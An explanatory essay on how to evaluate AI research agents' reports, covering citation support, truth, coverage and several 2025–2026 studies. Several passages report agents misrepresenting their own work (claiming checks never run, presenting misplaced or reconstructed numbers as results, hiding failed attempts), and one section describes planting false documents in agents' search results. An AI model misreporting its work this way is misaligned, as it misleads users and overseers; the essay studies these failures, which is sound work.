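There is a good case that it doesn't matter whether the agent used a cited source to write its answer. People often write from memory and look up the reference afterwards, and a reader who opens the page and finds the claim there has what they need. Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test applies regardless of how a sentence was produced. Developers also repair citations after the model has written its answer. *CiteFix* describes methods for doing this, which Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran developed after finding that models in their own product often struggled to attribute claims to the right source. Such repairs can improve support without changing how the model reached its answer.

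Wallat and colleagues reply that users should be able to judge a claim by the credibility of its source, which works only if the claim came from that source. They want a model that answers from memory to leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source, even though this would lower its citation recall. They worry most about fields such as law and medicine, where documents are complex and readers may struggle to check whether a source supports a claim.

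Writing a claim from memory and then finding a source for it works well when the model's memory is right and a suitable page exists. If its memory is out of date, the agent may find an old page that repeats the outdated claim. If no page supports the claim, it may cite the closest match.

How much damage this does depends on how easily the agent can find a page for a false claim. Suppose that 80% of the claims it writes from memory are true, and that it can find a supporting page for 95% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones. If it drops every claim without a page, the share of the remaining claims that are true is

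(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40) ≈ 90%

So looking for sources afterwards does some good. But if the agent could also find a page for 95% of the false claims, as might happen with popular myths, the share of true claims would stay at 80%, even though every remaining claim had a supporting page. (These figures are invented.) The brochure would also mislead an agent that reads before it writes, but that agent has a better chance of finding contrary evidence before it settles on an answer.

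How much it matters whether the agent relied on its sources therefore depends on what the council wants to know. The officer who checks the battery claim against the brochure has little need to know where the agent got it. But a council choosing an agent for next year's questions needs to know what the agent will do when the facts have changed.

The best way to settle the dispute would be to run the test that Wallat and colleagues left for future work. Researchers could change the battery life in the brochure from 12 years to 8 and run the agent again. If the report still gives 12 years and cites the brochure, the agent didn't rely on it. If the report gives 12 years but cites another page, the agent may have had good reason to reject the altered brochure. The researchers could then compare agents with equal support scores by their mistakes on questions whose answers had changed since training,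 or that had no answer online. If the agents that failed the brochure test made no more mistakes than the others, checking support would be enough in practice.

Zhan and colleagues did something close to the last part by changing details such as dates in short-answer questions, which produced 25 questions that no available evidence could answer. They mixed these with 25 answerable questions, ran each question twice, and counted an agent as correct on a question if either run was correct.

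| Agent | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 12% | 0% |
| Grok | 24% | 8% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 28% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% |

The agents from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity had the same overall rate of fabrication and citation errors, but Google's agent rejected none of the 25 unanswerable questions, while OpenAI's rejected seven and Perplexity's eight. Agents with similar grounding scores can therefore behave differently when no page answers the question. Qwen's and Salesforce's agents rejected most of the unanswerable questions, but they also got none of the answerable ones right, so they may just give up easily. These results support the worry that agents answer from memory and add citations afterwards, but they don't settle the dispute, because the numbers are small and some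 wrong answers may have come from misread pages.

### Claims about the agent's own work

Some claims in a report can't be confirmed by any outside source. Suppose the bus report added, "We checked these figures against three operators' accounts." To check that sentence, someone has to find out what the agent did. The sentence would make the council trust the report more, but it might not affect precision or recall at all, because Liu and colleagues don't require a source for a system's remarks about itself.

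Agents that run their own experiments make many claims like this. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of language model and agent software on 100 tasks based on published research. The agent had to form a hypothesis, search the literature, run code, analyse the results, write a report and review it.

In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored two historical texts for how far they explained behaviour by environment or by heredity. Its report described a cross-check that catalogued 30 environmental notes in one text and 14 claims about heredity in the other. The code contained no such catalogue, only 21 features that the agent had scored itself. The report also claimed that the agent had coded both texts in full, although its downloads had been cut short. An LLM judge gave the report full marks on every dimension without comparing it with the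 code.

Fei and colleagues had a judging agent search the code, data, logs and reports of all 800 runs for such failures. In 72% of runs, the code differed from the method the research agent claimed to have used. In 60.5%, the report made claims that the judge couldn't trace to anything the research agent had run. Citations that didn't support their sentence appeared in only 19% of runs, so a citation score would have missed many of the problems.

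The strongest models invented evidence less often. The judge found invented results in 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 with Qwen3.7-Max. But it found claims that went beyond the agent's work about equally often in all eight systems.

These rates are rough. The judge agreed fairly well with expert labels on 50 runs (Cohen's kappa 0.75), but the researchers had refined their categories on the same runs, so agreement could be lower on new ones. They also don't report the judge's accuracy for each kind of failure.

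An agent can also mislead by leaving out what went wrong. Fei and colleagues found that agents exaggerated their findings while concealing negative results or failed attempts in 78% of runs, and omitted limitations serious enough to invalidate the findings in 62%.

In one run, MiniMax-M3 was combining the results of several trials, but its web tool couldn't read one trial's tables because they were images. The agent filled in the missing averages from assumed starting values, calculated effect sizes with confidence intervals, and reported them as findings. It labeled the step a "reconstruction", but the intervals still made the results look more precise than the evidence allowed.

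### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) ask in *Beyond fabrication* whether agents invent the unsupported numbers in their papers or take real numbers from the wrong experiment. They used a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers on fifteen open scientific problems. An LLM judge passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. In a typical failure, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs recorded 320.

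The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 211 were results rather than settings or extraction errors:

- 158 matched the right result in the agent's files.
- 47 appeared in the files only for a different experiment, metric or run.
- 6 did not appear in the available files.

After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were misplaced in this way. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the result for the baseline the method was meant to beat. Another reported an overhead factor of 1.57, but the only matching value was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds.

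The researchers conclude that agents mostly misreport real results rather than invent new ones, but their control test weakens this conclusion. They altered the last digits of reported numbers to make them certainly wrong, and about 87% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files, because the files contain so many numbers. When they excluded large data dumps, 72% matched. So if the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, roughly 38 to 46 would have matched something by chance, which is close to the 47 that did.

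Some of the matches are too specific to be coincidences, such as the baseline's fidelity appearing under the new method's name, but the timer reading could be one. A better test would mix altered numbers in with the real ones and measure how often people called the altered numbers misplaced. The six missing numbers were not necessarily invented, because an agent may have calculated a result without saving it.

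Mixing up results and inventing them require different remedies. Software that copies results from the files into the report would prevent many mix-ups. If an agent invents numbers, the developer needs to stop it from reporting any result it can't trace to a run.

In either case, searching the files for the reported number is a poor check, because it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around the number with the labels in the files. For example, it linked an entropy of 0.8749 in one paper to an entry called "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487. The checker then repeats the comparison with up to ten nearby false values, and certifies the number only if the true value scores higher than all of them and passes a fixed threshold.

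The checker was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it certified (92%). But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were sound, so a missing certificate isn't evidence of an error. An LLM judge with the same evidence accepted 95% of the sound numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misplaced ones.

The checker also exposed a possible weakness in the benchmark's integrity scores. In the submissions it could process, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed about 93% and 92% of the official integrity criteria, yet the checker certified only 14% of Opus's numbers, compared with 63% of Sol's. The official judge traced only a few headline figures in each paper, and Opus usually got those right. But the researchers read 14 of Opus's uncertified numbers and found that some were sound and others appeared in no file, so they treat the difference between the models as a hypothesis.

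### Comparing the log with the report

Readers can use a log of an agent's searches, downloads and commands to check some claims that they can't check from the report alone. In another AutoResearch run, MiniMax-M3 cited a Volkswagen web page as the "primary source" for six sustainability ratings. The log showed that the model had never requested that page and that its repeated attempts to open similar pages had failed. The ratings must have come from search results or the model's memory. The page might exist and even contain the right ratings, so checking whether the link works or whether the page supports the ratings could miss the problem.

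A log can more easily disprove that an agent relied on a source than prove it. If the agent never received any text from a page, it can't have relied on that page, but an agent that downloaded the page may still have written from memory. The model's written reasoning can't prove reliance either, since Wallat and colleagues cite research in which models left out information that had clearly influenced their answers.

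Logs also show where the research itself went wrong. The benchmark by Zhan and colleagues breaks the user's question into separate requirements, and the agent's work into actions and claims. Besides checking claims against sources, it looks for relevant evidence that the agent found but didn't use, actions based on earlier false claims, and failures to do what the user asked. The score for this last problem is

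intent failure = (actions that strayed from the question / all actions) + (requirements no action addressed / all requirements)

OpenAI's agent failed to address 4% of the requirements, compared with 18% for Perplexity's and 19% for Google's. An agent can miss a requirement and still cite its sources correctly, for example by searching for part-time jobs when the user asked for full-time ones. Actions based on earlier false claims were rare, at under 2% for every agent tested. When false claims led to later errors, more than 57% of the original mistakes by Google's and OpenAI's agents came in the first third of the work, so checking early findings may be especially useful.

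These scores depend on what companies choose to show. Zhan and colleagues reconstructed the agents' steps from the companies' web pages, and they couldn't score Grok's planning because Grok's page doesn't show it. They chose most of the questions because two other agents had done badly on them, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. Their claim checker was 95% accurate on a standard set of general claims and 87% accurate on scientific ones. For the parts without an answer key, they relied on two people's review of 20 runs.

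The log also has to be read, usually by another language model if the run is long. In the AutoResearch study, a judging agent with access to all the files found 81% of the failures that experts had marked, while a single LLM call with only the transcript found 64%. The judging agent also followed a more detailed procedure, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the extra files. If the supplier provides a list of the pages the agent opened, the council could start with a simpler check, using a short program to flag any cited page that isn't on the list.

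## Whether a supported claim is true

An agent can cite a page's claim correctly and still leave the reader with a false belief if the page is wrong. Support and truth can therefore combine in four ways. The examples below come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI tools for legal research in the United States. Commercial tools gave the two false answers, and the researchers wrote the two true ones as illustrations.

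| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports it** | The Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right | Courts ask whether an abortion law imposes an "undue burden", citing a real case that describes this standard, which the Supreme Court has since overruled |
| **The source doesn't support it** | The Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | A paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules makes certain filing deadlines a limit on the court's jurisdiction, citing rules that contain no such paragraph |

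Citation precision and recall measure whether the cited source supports a claim (the rows of this table) but not whether the claim is true (the columns). The outdated abortion standard would get full marks because the cited case describes it. The true claim about marriage would get no marks if it cited *Miranda*, and the correct vaccine figure that Jeong found attached to an eye study would get none either.

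The share of an agent's claims that are true depends on three quantities:

share true = s × r + (1 − s) × u

Here s is the share of claims that their sources support, r is the share of those supported claims that are true, and u is the share of unsupported claims that happen to be true anyway. A citation score estimates only s. Imagine an agent that copies carefully from whatever ranks highest in the search results, so that s is 95% but r is only 80%. A rival picks better sources and cites them sloppily, with s at 80% and r at 97%. If u is 60% for both, then 79% of the first agent's claims are true and 90% of the rival's, although the first agent's citation score is 15 points higher. (These figures are invented.)

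The presence of citations is an even weaker signal. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test of products that answer questions from a set of documents. On questions not designed to expose gaps in the documents, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers, and 98% of them cited sources. All 70 of Gemini's wrong answers came with retrieved text, but so did nearly all its right ones. When an answer was wrong, usually the retrieved text didn't settle the question and the model answered anyway.

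### Grading legal answers for truth and support

Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 legal queries, including bar exam questions and questions based on a false premise. In spring 2024, they ran the queries on three commercial tools that search a legal database and pass the results to a language model. LexisNexis, which makes one of the tools, had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

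People with legal expertise graded every response by hand. They first decided whether it was correct, meaning factually accurate and relevant to the query. If it was, they also graded its "groundedness":

- Grounded: the main claims cite valid legal authority.
- Misgrounded: the main claims have citations, but the sources don't support them or don't apply.
- Ungrounded: the main claims have no citations.

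A response counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the queries and gave correct and grounded answers to 65%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33% and gave correct and grounded answers to about 42%. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave correct and grounded answers to only about a fifth, because most of its responses were refusals or lacked citations. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Another grader marked 48 of the responses from scratch and reached the same verdict on 85.4% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.77).

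The products have changed since 2024, so the rates are out of date. The researchers also graded groundedness only for correct answers. This combines the table's two false cells into one category, so the study can't show how often a false answer was supported by a source.

A false answer can match its source. In one example from Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made unauthorised camping on state land a crime. The decision it cited does describe that law, but the Missouri Supreme Court went on to hold the law unconstitutional. An LLM judge that received only the passage describing the law would probably accept the citation. Magesh and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring sources to be governing law, which makes their definition of support stricter than the usual one and closer to truth.

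### Real evidence about the wrong drug

In another test, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge had decided.

*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) examines the same kind of mistake in medicine. A system asked about drug X retrieves clinical evidence about drug Y and presents it as evidence about X. The researchers call this deceptive grounding because the answer may contain no invented findings, cite only real documents and score almost perfectly for faithfulness to them.

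Across the 13 models tested, error rates ranged from 8% to 87% under the conditions most likely to cause the error. Models with extra medical training did no better, with rates as high as 86.7%. A check of a system already in service is a better guide to ordinary use. Across 740 pairs of drugs and diseases, 7.8% of the system's answers had the error, rising to 13.6% for recently approved drugs, possibly because new drugs have fewer published studies and so the search results include more studies of other drugs.

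When the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, the models stopped attributing it to the wrong drug but invented evidence instead.

Strictly speaking, these claims belong in the bottom row of the table, since a trial of drug Y doesn't support a statement about drug X. But they can pass an automated check that looks for the finding in the source without checking which drug it concerns. For example, "It halved the risk of relapse" may match the paper exactly, even though the previous sentence shows that "it" refers to the wrong drug. Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test should catch this, because the checker must replace "it" with the drug's name before looking at the source.

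Caruzzo and colleagues added a check of whether the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. The check found 98.7% of the cases where the evidence did not apply, and 97.0% of its flags were correct. Developers can therefore fix this failure by measuring support more carefully, but no measure of support will detect a source that is itself false.

### One false document among the sources

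Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how research agents handle such a source. For each of the 100 tasks in *DeepResearch Bench*, they chose one specific conclusion and confirmed by hand that it was false. They then prepared documents that supported it, with different apparent publishers and styles, and inserted them into the agents' search results without publishing them online. The documents contained no hidden instructions to the agents.

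The main tests ran two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, on each of three models (DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro). The false conclusion counted as adopted only if the report endorsed it, not if the report merely mentioned or rebutted it. An LLM judge made that decision and matched human labels on 99.7% of 300 reports, so scoring errors are a minor concern here.

None of the reports adopted the false conclusion when no false document was available, but an average of 54.7% did when there was one. The chosen conclusions were so specific that an agent was unlikely to reach them by chance, so the zero rate doesn't show that the reports written without a false document were accurate.

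The researchers also varied the documents and when the agents met them, and ran some of the tests on Google's Gemini Deep Research. Apart from the first row, these results come from runs with up to three false documents:

| What varied | Setting | Six open-source combinations | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of documents | One | 54.7% | 27% |
| | Three | 61.0% | 54% |
| Apparent authority | High | 61.0% | 54% |
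| | Medium | 57.7% | 46% |
| | Low | 46.2% | 8% |
| Style | Research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| | Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| | News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| | Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |
| Search rank | Top of the list | 66.2% | Not tested |
| | Bottom of the list | 64.5% | Not tested |
| Timing | First search | 40.5% | Not tested |
| | Later searches | 44.2% | Not tested |
| | Just before writing | 85.5% | Not tested |

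The false document's effect depended most on when the agents read it and hardly at all on its search rank. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents that read it early had time to find other evidence that displaced it. The models may also give more weight to whatever they read last, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The agents often adopted the conclusion of a document that looked like a research paper without establishing that the research existed. It makes some sense to trust a paper more than a social media post, and a respected institution more than an unknown forum, but anyone can make a document look like a paper. The results for Gemini need more caution because the researchers couldn't alter its search results and instead supplied the documents as local files. An agent might reasonably assume that a user trusts the files they provide.

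An agent can avoid a false conclusion by rejecting the document or by never coming across it. The researchers separated the two:

adoption rate = share of tasks where the agent retrieved a false document × share of those tasks where it adopted the conclusion

With Intern-S1-Pro, DeerFlow retrieved the false documents in 94% of tasks and adopted their conclusion in 80.9% of those, for an overall adoption rate of 76%. WebThinker's overall rate was 55%, mainly because it retrieved the false documents less often, in 72% of tasks. It adopted their conclusion in 76.4% of those. Across the combinations of agent and model, the adoption rate after retrieval ranged from 51% to 81%. Qwen was the most resistant of the three models in both agents, although DeepSeek scores higher on a general index of capability.

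### Recognising a falsehood when asked

Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues had five models with access to search judge each document, and kept only those that all five called false. Three of those models then ran the agents, so the same model could call a document false when asked about it directly and later endorse its conclusion in a report.

The verdicts were unanimous because the researchers revised or dropped any document that a model accepted as true, so the experiment doesn't measure how well models detect false documents in general. But it does show that lack of ability can't fully explain the agents' mistakes. An agent writing a report searches for evidence about the user's question, so it may never search for evidence about a particular document, as a model does when asked to judge it.

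If this is right, telling the agent to check should help, and it did to some extent. The researchers tried two defences on DeerFlow. One was an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until reliable evidence supported it, and the other was a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim.

| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion, range across three models |
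|---|---|
| None | 60% to 76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37% to 57% |
| Second agent | 20% to 58% |
| Both | 15% to 62% |

Using both defences together worked best with DeepSeek and Qwen. With Intern-S1-Pro, it worked slightly worse (62%, where lower is better) than either defence alone (57% and 58%). The second agent ran on the same model as the first and searched the same results, including the false documents, so it could find a false document again and treat it as confirmation.

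### How far the experiment represents the ordinary web

The 54.7% measures what agents do with a false document, not how many of their reports are wrong. Every task had false documents made to fit its question, and the agents retrieved at least one of them in 72% to 98% of tasks when up to three were available. Most questions people ask won't have a false source so closely matched to them.

Some of the false conclusions also concerned methods or events that never existed. An agent can often find rebuttals of a popular myth, but it is unlikely to find a page denying the existence of something nobody has heard of. But the experiment may have been too easy in another way, because it excluded any document that had convinced even one of the five models, and an agent searching the web could come across such documents.

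Ordinary misinformation can mislead a model at least as much as some documents made for an experiment. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) reports tests of three small, older models on health questions. On neutrally worded questions, the models answered 86% to 95% correctly without documents, but only 58% to 64% when given existing documents with harmful advice. In one of the tests, accuracy was higher, at 68% to 78%, with documents that the researchers had rewritten to mislead. The models received the documents directly, so the tests don't show how often a research agent would find and use them.

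### Checking a claim against independent sources

To find out whether the bus batteries last 12 years, the council officer has to look beyond the brochure for evidence gathered in another way, such as an operator's maintenance records. This is difficult even for experts, who often accepted planted errors when they worked unaided in *DeepFact*. The search engine can make it harder by ranking passages too highly when they agree with a claim and missing explicit refutations. Sahoo and colleagues (2025) describe this as an "entailment trap" in their paper on a competition to find biomedical evidence. The officer should therefore also search for reports of batteries that failed early.

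Perhaps the officer finds the same figure in a trade magazine and on a city's transport blog. That looks like strong confirmation, but both may have copied it from the brochure. The difference is easiest to see with Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds:

odds after checking = odds before × L^k

L is how many times likelier a source is to give the figure if it is true than if it is false, and k is the number of independent sources. If the odds start at even and L is 3, one source raises the probability that the figure is true to 75%, two to 90% and three to about 96%. A magazine that simply copies the brochure will print 12 years whether or not the figure is right. Its L is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 75% however many copies the officer finds. (The value of 3 is only an illustration, and a manufacturer's brochure may deserve less.)

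*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) notes that the newsroom "two-source rule" counts independent sources rather than publications, because newspapers often print the same agency story or press release. Citation scores have no equivalent rule. If the bus report cited the brochure, the magazine and the blog for battery life, FACT would count three supported citations, because each has its own web address.

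Repetition can also sway language models. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects, along with documents that opposed each model's initial answer. Paraphrases of a single document changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, compared with 63% to 68% for distinct documents. A reader who noticed that the paraphrases came from one document would give the extra copies almost no weight.

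Repetition may not be as powerful as those figures suggest. When paraphrases changed an answer, it took slightly more documents on average (1.7 to 2.2, compared with 1.3 to 1.5), and one must have been enough in some cases. The models also had no web addresses or dates, which might have helped them recognise a common origin. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, increasing the number of false documents from one to five raised adoption by less than 4 points in the open-source agents, but Gemini's rate doubled when the number rose from one to three.

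The same caution applies to AI checkers that share a model, a collection of documents or a tool. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which models adopted an error from an outside source more readily when it matched a wrong answer they already found plausible. A second agent built on the same model is therefore most likely to miss the errors that the first one found plausible.

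Some systems handle copies by grouping sources that share an origin and keeping one from each group, according to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026). The officer can do this by hand by tracing the figure in each source back to where it first appeared. If every source took it from the brochure, the council has one source for the battery figure, and the report should say "The manufacturer claims that the batteries last 12 years". That sentence is true and would get the same citation score as the false one.

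## Whether the report leaves out what matters

The bus report lacks coverage because it leaves out the purchase price of an electric bus, which matters to the council's decision. Wording the battery claim carefully wouldn't fix this.

The name "citation recall" suggests a measure of coverage, since recall usually means the share of relevant things that a system found. But citation recall looks only at claims that the agent chose to make, while coverage starts from what the report should contain:

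coverage = points that matter and appear in the report / all points that matter

The repaired bus report scored 100% for recall without mentioning a price. If the agent added "Electric buses cost more to buy than diesel ones" and forgot the citation, recall would fall to 67%, even though the council would have learned something it needed. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that checks on a report's claims can't penalise it for knowledge it omits.

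### A report with no false sentences

Suppose there are twenty independent findings about the town's buses, all true and well sourced. Ten favour replacing the fleet now and ten favour waiting. One agent recommends replacement and reports only the ten findings in favour, while another recommends waiting and reports only the other ten. Both reports contain only true claims and score 100% for citation precision and recall, but they give opposite advice. A third agent reports all twenty findings but cites the wrong page for two of them, so it scores 90% and comes last.

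The odds rule that the officer used for the battery figure gives a rough idea of how much the omissions mislead a reader. Suppose each favourable finding is twice as likely if replacement is the better choice as if it isn't, and each unfavourable finding is half as likely. A reader who starts at even odds and sees only the first report's ten favourable findings should end up at 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of replacement. The ten missing unfavourable findings would bring the odds back to even.

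An agent can leave out important evidence without intending to mislead, for example by searching only for "benefits of electric buses". Checking the report sentence by sentence won't reveal the omission. The checker needs either evidence from outside the report or a rule about what a fair answer should contain.

### DeepTRACE

*DeepTRACE*, an audit by Venkit, Laban and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses a rule of this sort. In an earlier study, people who tried out AI search tools had identified 16 common failures, and the researchers turned many of these into eight measures. In 2025, they put 303 questions to the public websites of several search engines and research agents. Experts contributed 135 of the questions, and the other 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of disputed issues.

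A program splits each answer into statements and builds two matrices, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source the agent listed. The citation matrix records which sources each statement cites. The factual support matrix records which sources support each statement, according to an LLM judge, whether or not the statement cites them. In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations match an entry in the support matrix, so its citation accuracy is 4/7. The support matrix has ten entries, so the answer's citation thoroughness is 4/10.

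| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Answers to debate questions that lack statements for the position in the question, or lack statements against it |
| Overconfident answer | One-sided answers in the most confident of five grades of language |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help to answer the question, as a share of all statements |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that no statement cites, as a share of all listed sources |
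| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports, as a share of relevant statements |
| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to support all the supported statements, as a share of listed sources |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement, as a share of citations |
| Citation thoroughness | Accurate citations, as a share of all the accurate citations the answer could have made |

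The support matrix is a useful addition to precision and recall because it can distinguish a statement with a misplaced citation from one that none of the agent's sources supports. But both matrices contain only sources that the agent listed, so they can't reveal evidence it never found. Only the test for one-sided answers, which is also used to measure overconfidence, checks for omissions.

These are the results for five research agents, as percentages:

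| Measure | GPT-5 | YouChat | Perplexity | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | 54.7 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 94.8 | 80.1 |
| Overconfident answers | 15.2 | 19.6 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 11.2 |
| Relevant statements | 87.5 | 45.5 | 22.5 | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| Uncited sources | 0.0 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 32.6 | 14.5 |
| Unsupported statements | 12.5 | 74.6 | 97.5 | 90.2 | 53.6 |
| Source necessity | 87.5 | 63.2 | 5.5 | 31.2 | 33.1 |
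| Citation accuracy | 79.1 | 72.3 | 58.0 | 62.1 | 50.3 |
| Citation thoroughness | 87.5 | 83.5 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 27.1 |

The research modes were generally less overconfident than ordinary AI search, where between 19% and 82% of answers to debate questions were overconfident. GPT-5 and YouChat cited far more thoroughly than the ordinary search tools, which scored between 20% and 24%. Perplexity's rate of one-sided answers fell from 83% in ordinary search to 63% in research mode, but Copilot's rose from 49% to 95%. Yet Copilot's research mode gave no overconfident answers, so cautious language doesn't reliably show that an agent has considered the other side.

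ARI, another YouChat research mode, was the only agent that never gave a one-sided answer. Its citation accuracy was only 39%, about half of GPT-5's, so someone choosing an agent by citation accuracy would have rejected it.

### Can 97.5% be right?

The 97.5% figure for Perplexity means that its listed sources supported only one relevant statement in forty, which is hard to believe given the rest of its results. Its average answer had about 30 statements, of which 22.5%, or about seven, were relevant. If 97.5% of those had no support, Perplexity made roughly one supported relevant statement in every six answers. But its average answer had about six citations, and 58% of them, or three to four, led to a source that supported the statement.

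Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge had dismissed as filler. But the judge was instructed that sentences with a citation are almost always core statements. Averages don't have to multiply exactly, but this is a large mismatch. In the full results, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements also add up to exactly 100% for three of the seven systems in the research table, including GPT-5's agent. Separate measurements would rarely do that three times, so there may be a mistake in the calculations.

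The judge is another source of error. On 100 support checks, its verdicts correlated at 0.62 with those of human annotators, which Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. The audit relied on some 80,000 such checks. By default the judge was GPT-5, and GPT-5's own research agent did best on most measures, so the judge may have favoured it. The program also couldn't read about 15% of the links, so statements supported only by those pages would have looked unsupported.

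Other results for Perplexity are much lower. The same audit found that 31.6% of statements in Perplexity's ordinary search answers were unsupported, and Zhan and colleagues found that 9.8% of its research agent's claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved. Those studies used different questions and definitions, but their lower figures make it unwise to treat 97.5% as the agent's error rate.

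### When the evidence is lopsided

A balanced report can still be inaccurate, and one that gives both sides equal room on whether vaccines cause autism will mislead the reader. *DeepTRACE* doesn't check whether answers are correct, and its rule for one-sidedness is crude. An answer with 29 statements for a position and one against it passes, but an answer with only neutral statements fails. The questions are also leading. One is "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and an agent that lists reasons has arguably done what the user asked.

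This objection has less force against a pair of answers that the paper reproduces. GPT-5's research agent mostly argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why we should ban it, and against a ban when asked why we should not. Evidence that favours one side can't justify both answers. Asking every question in both forms would therefore be a better test, because it would identify agents that follow the user's framing without penalising those that report a real consensus.

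A report with good coverage includes the findings that could change a careful reader's decision. It can describe some of them as weak, and it doesn't have to give each side equal space. If nine operators saved money with electric buses and one didn't, a council deciding whether to buy them needs to know about the tenth operator and why its result was different. To measure coverage, someone has to decide what belongs in the report before reading it.

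### Expert checklists and DRACO

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research tasks in ten fields, including medicine, law and finance, has experts decide what matters in a report. The tasks come from requests to Perplexity's research agent in September and October 2025 where users were unhappy with the answer, judging by a thumbs-down or a negative follow-up. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific, and experts reviewed the final selection.

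Twenty-six experts wrote the checklists, called rubrics. For each task, one expert drafted a rubric with help from a language model and another proposed changes. The team then graded Perplexity's own agent with the rubric and returned the task to the first expert if the agent scored above 90%, which happened to about 45% of tasks. A final review sent back about 10%.

The finished rubrics have 39 criteria on average, each with a weight. An LLM judge marks every criterion as met or unmet, and

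score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of the positive criteria

with limits at 0 and 100%. Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights, down to −500 for a dangerous medical recommendation. An omission now has a cost. If "states the purchase price" is on the list, a bus report without it loses those points however good its citations are.

*DRACO* reports four separate scores. Completeness falls under "breadth and depth", and objectivity under "presentation". These are the results for five of the seven systems:

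| System | Factual accuracy | Breadth and depth | Presentation | Citations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity with Opus 4.6 | 67.9% | 66.0% | 90.3% | 64.6% | 70.5% |
| Perplexity with Opus 4.5 | 62.9% | 73.1% | 84.9% | 62.5% | 67.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 57.9% | 57.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 54.9% | 59.9% | 87.1% | 51.5% | 59.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 51.4% | 51.4% | 63.2% | 45.8% | 52.1% |

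The "factual accuracy" score largely measures coverage. Almost all of its criteria are facts that the report has to state correctly, so an agent loses the same points for omitting a fact as for getting it wrong. A false claim about anything else usually loses no points, because there are only 0.4 negative accuracy criteria per task. The presentation score combines objectivity with format and readability, so a one-sided report could still score 90%.

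The citation criteria partly measure coverage, because they call for citations to primary documents. An agent that finds the right documents is likely to do well on both citations and breadth, which may help explain why the two scores put 19 of the 21 pairs of systems in the same order.

*DRACO* comes from Perplexity, whose own agent scored highest. Some design choices made the test harder for that agent, such as picking requests that had disappointed Perplexity's users and revising rubrics on which the agent did too well. Other choices may have helped it. A language model rewrote the requests and added the kinds of context that go with successful results on Perplexity, and Claude ran as a standard model with search tools because Anthropic didn't offer its research mode to developers.

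Two other LLM judges also put Perplexity's best version, which uses Opus 4.5, in first place. It beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 7.4 points with the main judge, but by less than a point with each of the others. Its score ranged from 50% to 76% across the three judges. The ranking would be more convincing if an independent group reproduced it. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

### What a checklist misses

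A checklist can measure only the omissions its writers thought of. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*RubricAtlas*, 2026) estimated how much one expert source leaves out. They collected 3,079 Chinese financial research reports and sorted them into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers. For each type, they identified the questions the experts kept asking. For oil and gas producers, one was what gives a producer an advantage over its rivals and whether that advantage can last.

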